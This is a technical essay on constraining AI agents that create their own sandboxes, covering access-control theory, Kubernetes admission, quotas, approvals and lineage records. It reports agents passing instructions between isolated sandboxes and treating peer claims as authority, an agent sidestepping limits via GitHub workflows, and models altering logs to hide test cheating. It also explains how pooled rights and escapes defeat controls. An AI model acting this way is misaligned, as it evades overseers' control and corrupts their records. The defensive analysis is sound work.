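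In a rebuttal published in February 2026, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with manual work. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

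The Financial Times also reported a second outage. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The accounts of the first outage conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. The Decoder reports that the AI tools had the permissions of a human operator and that nobody had to review their changes. Amazon blames a misconfigured role. If both are right, the agent acted within permissions that were too broad. Amazon is correct that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But deleting and recreating an environment is a normal way to fix a sandbox, and an agent that often works in sandboxes might choose it more readily than an engineer who knows customers depend on the system.

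The case is weak evidence that permissions widen gradually, because Amazon doesn't explain how the role became too broad, and a single mistake could have caused it. It is better evidence that permission to create environments often comes with permission to delete them, and that an operator needs to restrict both to the environments the agent is supposed to manage.

### The access matrix and the safety question

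An operator might hope for a program that could read a system's permissions and rules and prove whether an agent could ever gain a certain kind of access. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) shows when such a program can exist.

They represented a system as an access matrix. Each row is a subject, something that can act, such as a running program. Each column is an object, something that a subject can have rights over, such as a file. Every subject is also an object. The cell P[*s*, *o*] lists the rights that subject *s* has over object *o*. The matrix for the testing agent might look like this just after it has created a Fedora sandbox:

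| | Testing agent | Release service | Fedora sandbox | Package store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing agent** | | | own | read |
| **Release service** | | | | read, publish |
| **Fedora sandbox** | | | | |

The matrix changes only through commands. A command first tests whether certain rights are present. If they all are, it carries out a fixed series of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command for sharing read access with a sandbox could be:

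If own ∈ P[agent, sandbox] and read ∈ P[agent, store], enter read into P[sandbox, store].

This command respects attenuation, because an agent can only share read access that it has. A second command could represent what Kubernetes allows when an agent and a powerful service share a namespace:

If own ∈ P[agent, sandbox] and publish ∈ P[service, store], enter publish into P[sandbox, store].

A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that didn't already contain it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can leak a given right. With only the first command and a command for creating sandboxes, "publish" can't leak because neither command adds it to a cell. Adding the second command makes the system unsafe, because "publish" can then leak in a single step.

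A leak isn't always a problem, since an owner who may share a file can always leak access to it. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether access can leak. An operator usually has a more specific question, such as whether the Fedora sandbox can ever publish to the package store. Tripunitara and Li define several versions of the question, including this one, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

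### Why no algorithm answers every case

A real system may have hundreds of commands, and a right might leak only after a long sequence of them. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but this result stands. They also proved that the more specific question is undecidable.

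The proof uses Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that moves along it, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will eventually reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any such machine:

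1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which puts the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another right, which only the subject under the head has over itself.
4. Each possible move becomes a command that tests for the current state and symbol, deletes those rights and enters the new ones.
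5. When the head moves past the last cell used so far, the command creates a new subject to extend the tape.

The right that represents the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that answered the safety question for every system could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

The matrix can imitate a Turing machine, which needs a tape with no fixed length, because the system can create a new subject whenever the tape runs out. If the set of subjects were fixed, the tape would have a fixed length, and an algorithm could check every arrangement of it.

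The theorem matters in practice even though nobody would write sandbox permissions that imitate a Turing machine. Harrison and colleagues also showed that safety can be undecidable for a single, fixed set of commands, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting matrix. A vendor therefore can't sell a checker that works for every set of rules a customer might write. An operator can still prove that a particular system is safe, as with the two harmless commands above, or choose rules from a restricted class for which a checker exists.

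### Rules that a program can check

Researchers have since mapped much of the boundary between rules that a program can check and rules that it can't. Bishop (1988), in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, surveys several of the results:

| Restriction on the rules | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
| Commands never delete or destroy anything | No |
| The same, and each command tests at most two rights | No |
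| The same, and each command tests only one right | Yes |
| Each command performs a single operation | Yes |
| No command creates anything | Yes, but possibly very slowly |
| Children never exceed their parents, and types can't create each other in a loop | Yes |
| Take-grant rules | Yes, and quickly |

Whether a right can leak is decidable when each command performs only one operation, because a command that creates a subject can't also give anyone rights over it. New subjects all start out identical, with no rights assigned, so a checker doesn't need to consider creating more of them. Finding a leak can still take exponential time if the commands are part of the input. Tripunitara and Li found errors in the 1976 paper, including one in this part, for which they supplied a corrected proof.

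This restriction doesn't suit sandboxes. An agent that creates a sandbox normally needs control of it straight away, which takes one operation to create the subject and another to enter the right. Harrison and colleagues called systems restricted this way "not terribly realistic".

The rule about parents and children is more useful. It comes from a model that assigns each subject a type and requires that a child never have more rights than its parent. The model also requires that no type create another type that can, directly or through its descendants, create the first. Suppose an agent can create test sandboxes, and a test sandbox can create only temporary containers that can't create anything. There is no loop, so an algorithm can decide whether a right leaks. If a test sandbox could start another agent, there would be a loop, and this guarantee would no longer apply, even if no child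 had more rights than its parent.

### What a cap on environments adds

A cap also makes the safety question decidable, because it leaves only a finite number of possible matrices. Suppose a system has one agent, at most 20 sandboxes, nine files and services, and five kinds of right. The matrix has 21 rows and 30 columns, so 21 × 30 × 5 = 3,150 rights can each be present or absent. That allows 2³¹⁵⁰ matrices, a number with 949 digits.

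When the number of possible access matrices is finite, an algorithm can decide whether a system is safe, but it won't necessarily be fast. Harrison and colleagues warn that a limit on created objects "will not make the decision of the safety question easy". They proved that without creation the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. The worst cases probably take exponential time. Many real systems would be much easier to check, since their rules prevent most of the matrices from occurring.

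The cap can apply to the number of environments that exist at one time, so the agent can still replace old ones. If the rules distinguish sandboxes only by their rights, a new sandbox can take over a deleted one's row without increasing the number of possible matrices. But the cap has to cover everything that appears in the matrix. An agent limited to 20 sandboxes but free to create any number of storage volumes or service accounts can still add new objects without limit.

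A proof also applies only to the system as modeled. Bishop distinguishes a safe model from a secure system, which must also implement the model correctly. A matrix of OpenAI's sandboxes might have listed the package service as a place to download software but not as a place to leave notes. An account with an outside host would be missing from the operator's matrix altogether.

### The take-grant model

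The take-grant model allows unlimited creation. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) nevertheless gives a security test for the model whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

The model represents a system as a graph. Each subject or object is a point, and an arrow from one point to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. Two of these rights are special, and the graph can change in only four ways:

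- Take. A subject with the "take" right over something can acquire any right that it holds.
- Grant. A subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right that the subject holds.
- Create. A subject can create a new point and have any rights over it.
- Remove. A subject can give up rights that it holds.

For sandboxes, "take" might represent the power to use the credentials inside an environment, and "grant" the power to put credentials there.

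If every point is a subject and they all cooperate, subject *x* can acquire a right over *y* exactly when some subject already has that right and a chain of take or grant arrows connects that subject to *x*. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter. When some points are passive objects, the test still depends on chains but has extra conditions.

The test still works when agents create environments, because a new point starts out connected only to its creator. Taking and granting can add direct connections between points that a chain already links, but they can't join two groups that had no chain between them. The groups remain separate however many environments the agents create, so an algorithm can find them once, at the start.

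It is less intuitive that the direction of an arrow doesn't matter, and this is true because subjects can create new objects. Snyder's *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1980) gives an example with two subjects, *a* and *c*. Subject *a* can grant rights to *c* but can't take any from it, and *c* has a right that *a* lacks. Subject *a* creates a new object and gives *c* the power to put rights into it. Subject *c* puts its right there and *a* takes it out, so the right moves from *c* to *a*, against the direction of the original arrow.

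If agents can create environments and hand over control of them, an operator who gives agent *a* the power to configure agent *c* also makes it possible for access to pass from *c* to *a*, which the operator might not expect. Bishop calls a connected group of subjects an island, and every member of an island can obtain any right that another member has.

This speed comes from fixing the rules in advance. An operator can't add a special command for an unusual case and still rely on the test. Kubernetes and AWS let customers write much more varied rules, so an operator who wants this kind of guarantee can use only a small part of what the platforms offer.

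### How two agents can pool narrow rights

Attenuation limits each agent separately. Suppose an operator wants to make sure that no agent can both read private code and send data to the internet. A parent process that has both kinds of access starts two agents and gives each of them only one. The agents share a storage volume so that they can work on the same project:

| | Read private code | Send data to the internet | Use the shared volume |
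|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent B | No | Yes | Yes |
| A and B together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both agents have fewer rights than their parent, so each passes a check for attenuation. But agent A can copy code to the shared volume, and agent B can then read the copy and send it out, which is what the operator wanted to prevent.

This can happen without either agent intending it. Agent A might save a log that quotes some of the code, and agent B might upload the whole volume as a backup. When agents do cooperate, as in the July incident, the operator can't assume that such an accident will be rare.

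No right has moved from one agent to the other, so an access matrix would be the same before and after. A checker for the safety question would correctly report that agent B never gained permission to read the private code. In earlier work, Bishop and Snyder extended the take-grant model to cover this case by adding rules for information as well as rights. Under one of these rules, if one subject can write to a place and another can read from it, information can pass from the first to the second. Bishop assumes that any information that can flow this way already has, which is sensible for an operator who can't inspect every file.

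Attenuation does guarantee something about the pair. If R_P is the set of the parent's rights, and R_A and R_B are the sets given to its children, then:

R_A ⊆ R_P and R_B ⊆ R_P, so R_A ∪ R_B ⊆ R_P

Children that pool their rights can't exceed what their parent had, no matter how many of them there are. This guarantee is valuable if the parent has little access, but weak if the parent is a harness or a coordinating agent with wide access, because the parent divided its rights to keep them apart and pooling recombines them.

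The guarantee also fails when the agents have different parents. One team's agent might only be able to read private code, while another team's agent can only browse the web. If their children share a package service that accepts files, the children can do together what neither parent could do alone.

Snyder's measure of the cooperation needed to transfer rights, which he calls conspiracy, is the smallest number of subjects that must act. When the subjects are people, a higher number is reassuring because each additional person might refuse or report the plan. Five copies of one model working on similar tasks are probably much less independent of each other than five employees, so a transfer that requires all five copies is less reassuring than one that requires five employees.

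To catch pooling, a checker has to examine groups of agents. It can treat all environments that can exchange data as one subject, add up their rights, and reject any new environment that would complete a forbidden combination. In the example, it would reject the request to attach the shared volume to agent B's sandbox. A service that every sandbox can write to would put them all in one group, forcing the checker to reject many harmless requests. The groups stay small if sandboxes can only read from shared services.

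## Setting limits on what an agent may create

A check on groups of environments is useful only if the control plane runs it before creating anything. Kubernetes can run such checks because every request to its orchestration API goes through the same stages. An operator limits an agent by writing rules for those stages, but a rule written for the wrong stage may have no effect.

### From request to environment

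Suppose the testing agent may write its own specifications within limits. It requests a Fedora sandbox with eight processors but gives no expiry time. The harness sends the request to the API under the harness's own account.

| Stage | What the control plane does | What this can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Matches the credential to an account | Forged, expired or unknown credentials | A valid credential in the wrong hands |
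| Authorisation | Checks whether the account may create this kind of object in this namespace | Attempts to edit templates or use another team's namespace | The contents of the specification |
| Altering checks | Fill in or replace settings, such as a missing expiry time | Omissions and unsafe defaults | Settings that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Refusing checks | Test the finished specification | Forbidden identities, privileged pods, public load balancers | What the code will do later |
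| Quota | Adds the request to current use and compares the total with a cap | Too many environments, or ones that are too large | Misuse of resources within the cap |
| Creation | Starts the pod and applies the network rules | Specifications that the cluster can't run | Network rules that nothing enforces |
| Expiry | Deletes the sandbox | Forgotten environments | Files and data that have already left |

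Authentication identifies accounts, so if five agents work through one harness account, the control plane can't tell them apart. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six national agencies wrote together, recommends giving each agent a separate identity with its own keys.

Kubernetes authorisation rules cover the action, the kind of object and the namespace. Permission to create Sandboxes therefore applies to any Sandbox in the namespace, whether it has two processors or 64. Size, identity and network can only be checked at later stages.

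Admission control consists of checks that can alter a sandbox's specification and checks that can refuse it. Kubernetes runs the altering checks first, so that the refusing checks apply to the final specification. In the example, an altering check could add a two-hour expiry and switch the sandbox to gVisor. The harness should report such changes to the agent, which might otherwise think the package caused a failure that came from gVisor.

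Kubernetes applies admission control when someone makes a request and doesn't recheck objects that already exist. An administrator who bans an identity still has to find the existing sandboxes that use it. If the check runs as a separate service, the operator also has to decide whether to refuse or accept every request when that service is down. Refusing them stops the agents' work, and accepting them removes the limit until the service recovers.

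The agent's request creates a Sandbox object, and the controller then sends a second request, under its own account, to create the pod. A rule that applies only to the agent's account therefore won't cover the pod. Kubernetes also counts processors when it creates pods, so the API can accept the Sandbox and then reject its pod for lack of quota. An agent that gets a success message but no working sandbox may well send the request again.

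### Templates and attenuation

Templates are attractive mainly because an administrator can review a template's settings once, however many sandboxes agents make from it. They work badly for needs that nobody foresaw, and administrators may respond by writing one broad template that suits every task. Several narrow templates and a quick way to request another would be safer.

Attenuation is more flexible because the limit depends on the parent. For an environment it has to cover several settings at once:

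- the child's processors come out of the parent's remaining allowance;
- the child expires no later than the parent;
- the child can contact only destinations that the parent can contact;
- the child can use only service identities that the parent may use.

Suppose the parent sandbox expires at 17:00 and can reach two websites, and its agent requests a child that expires at 18:00 and can also reach a third. The control plane could shorten the child's lifetime automatically, but it should refuse the third website and tell the agent, because the child may not be able to do its job without that site.

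Kubernetes makes none of these comparisons when it creates a pod. The operator has to write them as admission checks, which need a reliable record of which environment is the parent. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, says delegated authority should narrow at every step of a chain. Narrowing doesn't stop two child environments from pooling what they have, as the previous section explained.

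### Credentials, egress and lifetime

These three limits work best as defaults, because the dangerous setting is then one that somebody has to ask for.

The NVIDIA team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses recommends starting a sandbox with no credentials or a minimal set, then adding only those the current task needs (*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*). A broker outside the sandbox can supply short-lived tokens on demand. Some products keep even the token out of the sandbox. In Deno Sandbox, which Willison describes, the code holds only a placeholder, and a proxy replaces it with the real key when the code contacts an approved service. This prevents the code from stealing the key, but the code can still use it for anything the service permits while the sandbox runs.

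Denying egress by default means listing the destinations a sandbox may contact and blocking the rest. The list can allow more than it appears to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports a case in which files left a user's sandbox through a connection to Anthropic's own service, which the product requires. The filter had checked only the destination. Anthropic's engineers now treat approving a domain as granting access to every function available there, and their proxy passes only requests that carry the sandbox's own session token. The testing agent's approval for a package site should therefore cover downloads but not uploads.

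Fixed lifetimes limit what builds up in a sandbox. NVIDIA warns that a long-running sandbox collects credentials, private code and tools from earlier work, which an attacker could use. It suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding sandboxes regularly, for example once a week for virtual machines. A lifetime the agent can extend whenever it likes isn't a limit, so renewals should go through the same checks as new requests.

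Paused environments need an expiry time too. Agent Sandbox's documentation describes a pause function that frees a sandbox's computing resources but keeps its state, and says the sandbox resumes automatically when a network connection arrives. If the quota counted only processors in use, an agent could keep any number of paused sandboxes, each with its files intact.

### Where the rules are kept

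These limits work only if the agent cannot edit them. The six agencies recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges. They also recommend forbidding unapproved delegation that has no expiry timer and no record of who granted what.

NVIDIA is stricter about an agent's configuration files because they often contain commands that run outside the sandbox. It recommends preventing the agent from changing them even if the user approves, so that a person has to make the edit directly.

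Operators may overlook where the control plane's rules come from. Many organisations keep templates and quotas in a code repository, and an automated process copies them to the cluster. A coding agent that can merge changes into that repository has administrative authority over the cluster, even without an account there. To prevent this, the operator can move the rules to a separate repository or require a person to approve every change to them.

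### Permissions boundaries in AWS

In AWS, a policy attached to a user or role lists what that identity may do. An administrator can also attach a permissions boundary, which sets the most that such a policy can grant. An action has to appear in both:

| Action | In the policy | In the boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start test machines | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read test data | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
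| Publish packages | Yes | No | Refused |
| Write to the test log | No | Yes | Refused |

If P is the set of actions in the policy and B is the set in the boundary, the effective permission E is their intersection:

E = P ∩ B

Here E contains only starting test machines and reading test data. The last row of the table shows that a boundary grants no permissions by itself.

Boundaries are most useful when an agent may create identities for its environments. An administrator can allow the agent to create roles only if each one carries boundary B. The agent can then write any policy P, even one that lists every action in AWS, because P ∩ B contains nothing outside B.

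This doesn't guarantee attenuation, because AWS compares the new role with the boundary, not with the agent's own permissions. If the boundary allows reading a customer database that the agent can't read, the agent can still create a role that can read it. To guarantee attenuation, the administrator has to choose a boundary within the agent's own permissions.

The administrator must also prevent the agent from editing the boundary, removing it from a role, or passing an older role that never had one. The boundary also has exceptions in AWS. For example, a storage bucket's own policy can sometimes grant a user access that the boundary doesn't limit.

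### A shared quota of 20 processors

Suppose the testing agent and everything it creates share a quota of 20 processors. The agent wants to run three tests at once, each in a sandbox with eight processors. The first two sandboxes use 16. A third would bring the total to 24, so the control plane rejects it, even though four processors in the quota are still unused.

To compare the agent's options, we assume that each test takes 30 minutes on eight processors and that its speed is proportional to the number of processors. Each test therefore needs 240 processor-minutes.

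| Response | Processors in use | Time until all three tests finish |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the first two tests finish | 16, then 8 | 60 minutes |
| Shrink the third sandbox to four processors | 20, then 4 | 60 minutes |
| Ask for four more processors and get them after 10 minutes | 16, then 24, then 8 | 40 minutes |
| Request three sandboxes of six processors from the start | 18 | 40 minutes |

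The last option is the best one that needs nobody's help, but the agent can choose it only if it knows the quota before it starts. Letting agents look up their remaining quota will therefore reduce the number of refusals. A refusal should also include how many processors are free and when the next sandbox expires, since an agent that receives an error with no details has little reason to change its request.

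Waiting and shrinking take equally long only if all the work can be split between processors. If 10 minutes of each test can't be split, the smaller sandbox needs 50 minutes instead of 60, which makes shrinking the better choice. But shrinking can also change the result, because a fault that appears only when eight processors work at once might not appear on four, and the agent would then report a pass.

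Asking for more processors is worthwhile only if someone answers within half an hour, because by then the first two tests will have finished and the agent can have its eight processors without an exception. If an administrator grants the extra four, the grant should end with the job. Otherwise the quota stays at 24, and the next exception would be added to that.

Agents that share a quota can deadlock while waiting for more of it. Suppose two agents share a quota of 20 processors, and each holds a sandbox with eight and needs another of the same size to finish. Only four processors are free, and neither agent will release its sandbox, so neither can proceed. Fixed lifetimes eventually break the deadlock, but the work in the expired sandbox is lost. A better rule is to make agents request everything they need at the same time, so that the control plane grants all of it or none.

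An agent may also look for machines elsewhere. Willison asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to test a product that runs small virtual machines, and the agent found that its own environment couldn't run them. It set up a temporary GitHub workflow and ran the tests on GitHub's machines. Willison considered this a creative solution, and there is no sign that it caused harm. But if an agent did the same under a quota, the quota would appear to be working, because the agent's requests would stop and its work would still get done. The agent's instructions should specify which responses to a refusal are acceptable, and the egress rules should block the others.

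### Human approval

A person could approve each new environment, but Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, pay less attention to each permission prompt as the number of prompts grows. Users approved about 93% of prompts, though that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

When Anthropic added a sandbox where the agent could work mostly without interruption, permission prompts fell by 84%. Experienced users approved requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also stepped in more often while the agent was working. This supervision only works if the user can tell when the agent has gone off course, and Anthropic expects it to work less well with groups of agents.

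NVIDIA advises against reusing approvals to reduce the number of prompts. It says approvals "should never be cached or persisted", because one legitimate approval can enable later abuse. Suppose a person lets the testing agent create one Fedora sandbox with access to a private package store. If the harness stores this as permission for all Fedora sandboxes, the next request will go through even if an attacker's planted text prompted it. An approval should therefore specify the exact size, identity, destinations and lifetime, and it should expire after one use.

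A template may look like exactly the kind of reusable approval that NVIDIA warns about. The difference is in how people make the decision. An administrator writes a template in advance, with time to examine it and no agent waiting for an answer. NVIDIA's own scheme has four tiers, only one of which requires a person to respond during the task. The testing agent's requests could fit into it like this:

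| Tier | Example for the testing agent |
|---|---|
| Blocked, and no user can approve it | Using a production identity or creating a public load balancer |
| Allowed without asking | Creating a sandbox from an approved template, within the quota |
| Allowed by a specific exception | Downloading from one private package store |
| Everything else, with a new approval each time | Contacting a new website or exceeding the quota |

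The six agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They recommend checkpoints for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems, allowing network egress or deleting critical records.

Software can take over some approvals. Claude Code has a mode in which a second model reviews actions, and Anthropic reports that this mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. This is much better than no review, but an agent that tries often enough will get such an action through. The agencies suggest having several agents approve decisions with moderate stakes. This adds little if the approvers can exchange messages with the requester, because an agent may treat another agent's claim as authorisation, as the July incident showed.

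Human approval also fails if the person has been deceived. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a task that would send credentials to an outsider. Claude completed it in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only limits on the environment would have helped, because the instruction came from the user.

### Official guidance

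The six agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published their guidance on 1 May 2026, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced. They advise organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

Several of their recommendations apply directly to an agent that creates environments:

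- A central service checks identity and permission for every request.
- Credentials expire when the job is complete, and the operator revokes extra rights as soon as a subtask ends.
- Operators keep a register of approved agents and deny access to any agent that isn't on it.
- Rate limits interrupt tasks that run for too long.

To explain the first recommendation, the agencies describe an organisation that checks a customer-support agent's permissions only once, when the agent starts. An attacker who later takes over one of the agent's components can use permissions that a new check would have refused. A harness that checks the testing agent's permissions only at the start of a session, and then creates sandboxes for hours, would have the same weakness.

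If every new agent, including a subagent, needs an entry in the register before it can do anything, then whoever controls the register controls how many agents there are. An automated process that registers each one on request would still record the agents but would no longer limit their number.

The Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations to increase agents' autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. For provisioning, an organisation could start by letting an agent request sandboxes from a template, within a small quota, and let it configure them only after a period without problems.

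In its February 2026 concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task requires. NIST also asks how an agent can prove that it has the authority for an action, and whether its permissions should change when it gains new tools. The paper doesn't answer these questions.

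NIST's first question is the hard one to answer for provisioning, because the best argument for letting agents provision their own sandboxes is that some needs appear only during the task. Templates and quotas are a partial answer because they let the operator set an upper limit on what an agent can have, while the agent decides how much of that to use.

AI companies already give agents much more access than the agencies advise. Anthropic says that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. It argues that more is now lost by not using agents as well, so the right response is to limit the damage they could do. The agencies advise organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. Both want firm limits on what an agent can reach, but they disagree about how much to rely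 on those limits today.

### A shared control plane or one virtual machine

An operator can apply these limits in two ways. In a brokered design, the agent sends each request to a service that holds the credential for a shared control plane, and the service creates environments that meet the rules. In the other design, which Docker's product uses, the agent can create any container inside one strongly isolated virtual machine.

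The single machine needs far fewer rules, and its size serves as the quota. If it has 20 processors, the three containers from the example can all run at once, because Linux divides the available processors among them. Under the earlier assumption about speed, the 720 processor-minutes of work take 36 minutes, which is better than any of the responses to the refused request. One egress filter covers every container, and deleting the machine deletes them all. The agent needs no account on the shared control plane, so it can't overload the control plane or use it to gain a stronger identity.

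If nothing can grant exceptions to a limit, nobody can be persuaded to make a wrong one, either. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, and Anthropic notes that a misleading prompt or a tired user could lead that process to make the wrong exception. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for general office work, ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, and no component could grant exceptions. This design was fragile, though, because the product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside the machine and kept code execution inside.

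Unlike a single machine, the brokered design can supply Windows as well as Linux, spread work over many computers, and give each environment its own kernel. A hosted machine often can't start further virtual machines, an obstacle Claude Fable 5 met in Willison's test. A broker also keeps a record of each environment where the agent can't reach it. Companies that used Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic's solution was to export event logs afterwards, which isn't the same as live monitoring.

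The broker is a weak point because operators usually have to write at least part of it. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software in its products held up, while the flaws appeared in components its own engineers had built around it. A broker that accepts only a template name and a number of copies leaves less room for such mistakes than one that interprets full specifications.

A combination works best for the testing agent. It can create any number of Debian, Fedora and Alpine containers inside one virtual machine. Windows needs a separate machine, created from a template, which the agent can request through a broker. The broker then handles two requests instead of possibly dozens, and a person could realistically review both.

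### Whether limits matter if isolation fails

If an agent can get out of its sandbox, its quota and its list of approved websites may no longer apply. This is a realistic concern, since the security firm Trail of Bits found in August 2026 that a cyber-capable model could repeatedly get out of a standard virtual machine (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*).

But the limits don't all sit in the same place. Suppose that code takes over the physical machine on which its sandbox runs:

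| Limit | What remains of it |
|---|---|
| Templates and admission control | Still apply to new requests |
| Shared quota | Still caps new environments, but not use of the machine itself |
| No credentials in the sandbox | Weaker, because the machine may hold credentials for other environments |
| Egress filter on the same machine | Nothing |
| Egress filter elsewhere in the network | Still applies |
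| Fixed lifetime | Still works if the operator can shut the machine down from outside |

The objection therefore holds only for limits that the compromised machine enforces. An operator can address it by moving the egress filter to separate equipment and keeping environments with powerful identities off machines that run agents' code.

Whether layers fail independently matters more than how many there are. Suppose isolation fails in one attempt out of 100, and a separate egress filter also fails in one out of 100. If the failures are independent, both happen in one attempt out of 10,000. If half of the isolation failures also disable the filter, because it runs on the same machine, both happen in one out of 200, which is 50 times as often. Even at the lower rate, the chance of at least one double failure over 10,000 independent attempts is about 63%, and it will be higher if agents share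 what they learn.

Even with good isolation, the other limits are still needed. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) recalls how agents in "separately-isolated sandboxes" instructed one another through OpenAI's package service. In the same passage, which Willison quotes, he argues that email or shared documents could serve the same purpose between personal agents belonging to different people. Together, those are the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to the next. Stronger isolation would not address this, because the instructions travel through a channel that each agent is allowed to use.

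CoSAI similarly distinguishes sandboxing, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, from bounded authority, which determines what the agent may do once it gets there. No sandbox would have prevented the mistake in CoSAI's example, in which a gym's booking agent had a permission that covered the right interface but wasn't restricted to one customer's reservation.

People who accept that both are necessary still disagree about which failed in 2026. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, blamed weak sandboxes and thought an openly available model from 2025 could have done much the same as OpenAI's agents in most networks. Green's account gives this view some support. Green reports that a team at OpenAI noticed an agent posting to the message board in late May and did nothing, and that the company left a known Linux kernel flaw unpatched when it rebuilt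 the package service in July. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that AI safety researchers instead mostly treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment, meaning a failure to make models pursue what their developers intend. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between the two groups.

The dispute matters less for setting limits than it might seem, because better training would make harmful requests rarer and better containment would reduce the harm from those that remain. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked in October 2026 for systems with "limits we can test". Operators can test a quota or an egress filter today, but they have no comparable test for a model's intentions.

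The same month, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which calls for both better alignment and stronger sandboxes. It recommends that organisations at first disconnect cyber-capable models from the internet, and that an international body then develop standards for giving them more access. Disconnection is the strictest form of egress control, and how much it limits an agent depends on the task. The testing agent could work offline if the operator copied in the necessary packages beforehand and made the copies read-only, but an agent that has to consult current web pages could not.

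## Records, responsibility and shutdown

When a limit fails or is too loose, the operator has to find what the agent created and stop it. An administrator who finds an unfamiliar Fedora sandbox should be able to learn who asked for it, which agent created it and from which environment, what rule allowed it, what it reached, and whether it still exists.

The records needed to trace a sandbox are usually spread across different systems. The orchestration API logs the account behind each request, the egress filter logs destinations, and the harness stores the conversation in which the agent decided to make the request. Lineage, the record of which agent created each environment and from which parent environment, links these records.

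### A sample lineage record

A complete record of the testing agent's second Fedora sandbox, the one it requests to try an older library, might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | fedora-2 | |
| Responsible person | J. Ortiz, release engineering | Who asked? |
| Task | Test version 4.2 before release | Who asked, and why? |
| Requesting agent | test-agent-31, under its own account | Which agent created it? |
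| Parent environment | workspace-1 | From where? |
| Rule | Fedora template, version 7; shared quota of 20 processors | What allowed it? |
| Service identity | package-reader | What could it reach? |
| Destinations contacted | Package store, downloads only | What did it reach? |
| Created, expires | 14:05, 16:05 | |
| Last confirmed state | Deleted at 14:40 | Does it still exist? |

The control plane should identify the agent and the parent from the request's credential, because an agent that fills in these fields itself may get them wrong. The template's version matters because an administrator may later edit the template. The last row has to come from a check of the cluster, since a deletion request can fail.

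Parent fields link the separate records into a tree. A reader can trace fedora-2 up to workspace-1 and then to Ortiz, or follow the links down from workspace-1 to list everything to shut down.

When several agents share a credential, such as a single harness account, the record doesn't identify which agent made a request. The auditor has to guess by comparing timestamps with the agents' conversations. OpenAI designed its research sandboxes' network controls partly to prevent "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions". Yet many of those sandboxes held the same credential for the package service, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had left a note there.

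A missing parent field does more damage because it also hides that environment's descendants. In the earlier spawning example, each environment starts five others for four generations, which makes 781 in all. If one of the first five loses its parent field, a search from the top misses that environment and its descendants, a total of 156, and they keep running after the operator believes the job is over.

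### Keeping logs and stop controls out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can remove evidence of a mistake, intentionally or not. In its review of the July incident, OpenAI found that some models had tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that automated graders wouldn't notice cheating. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. OpenAI found little evidence that the models were trying to deceive human reviewers.

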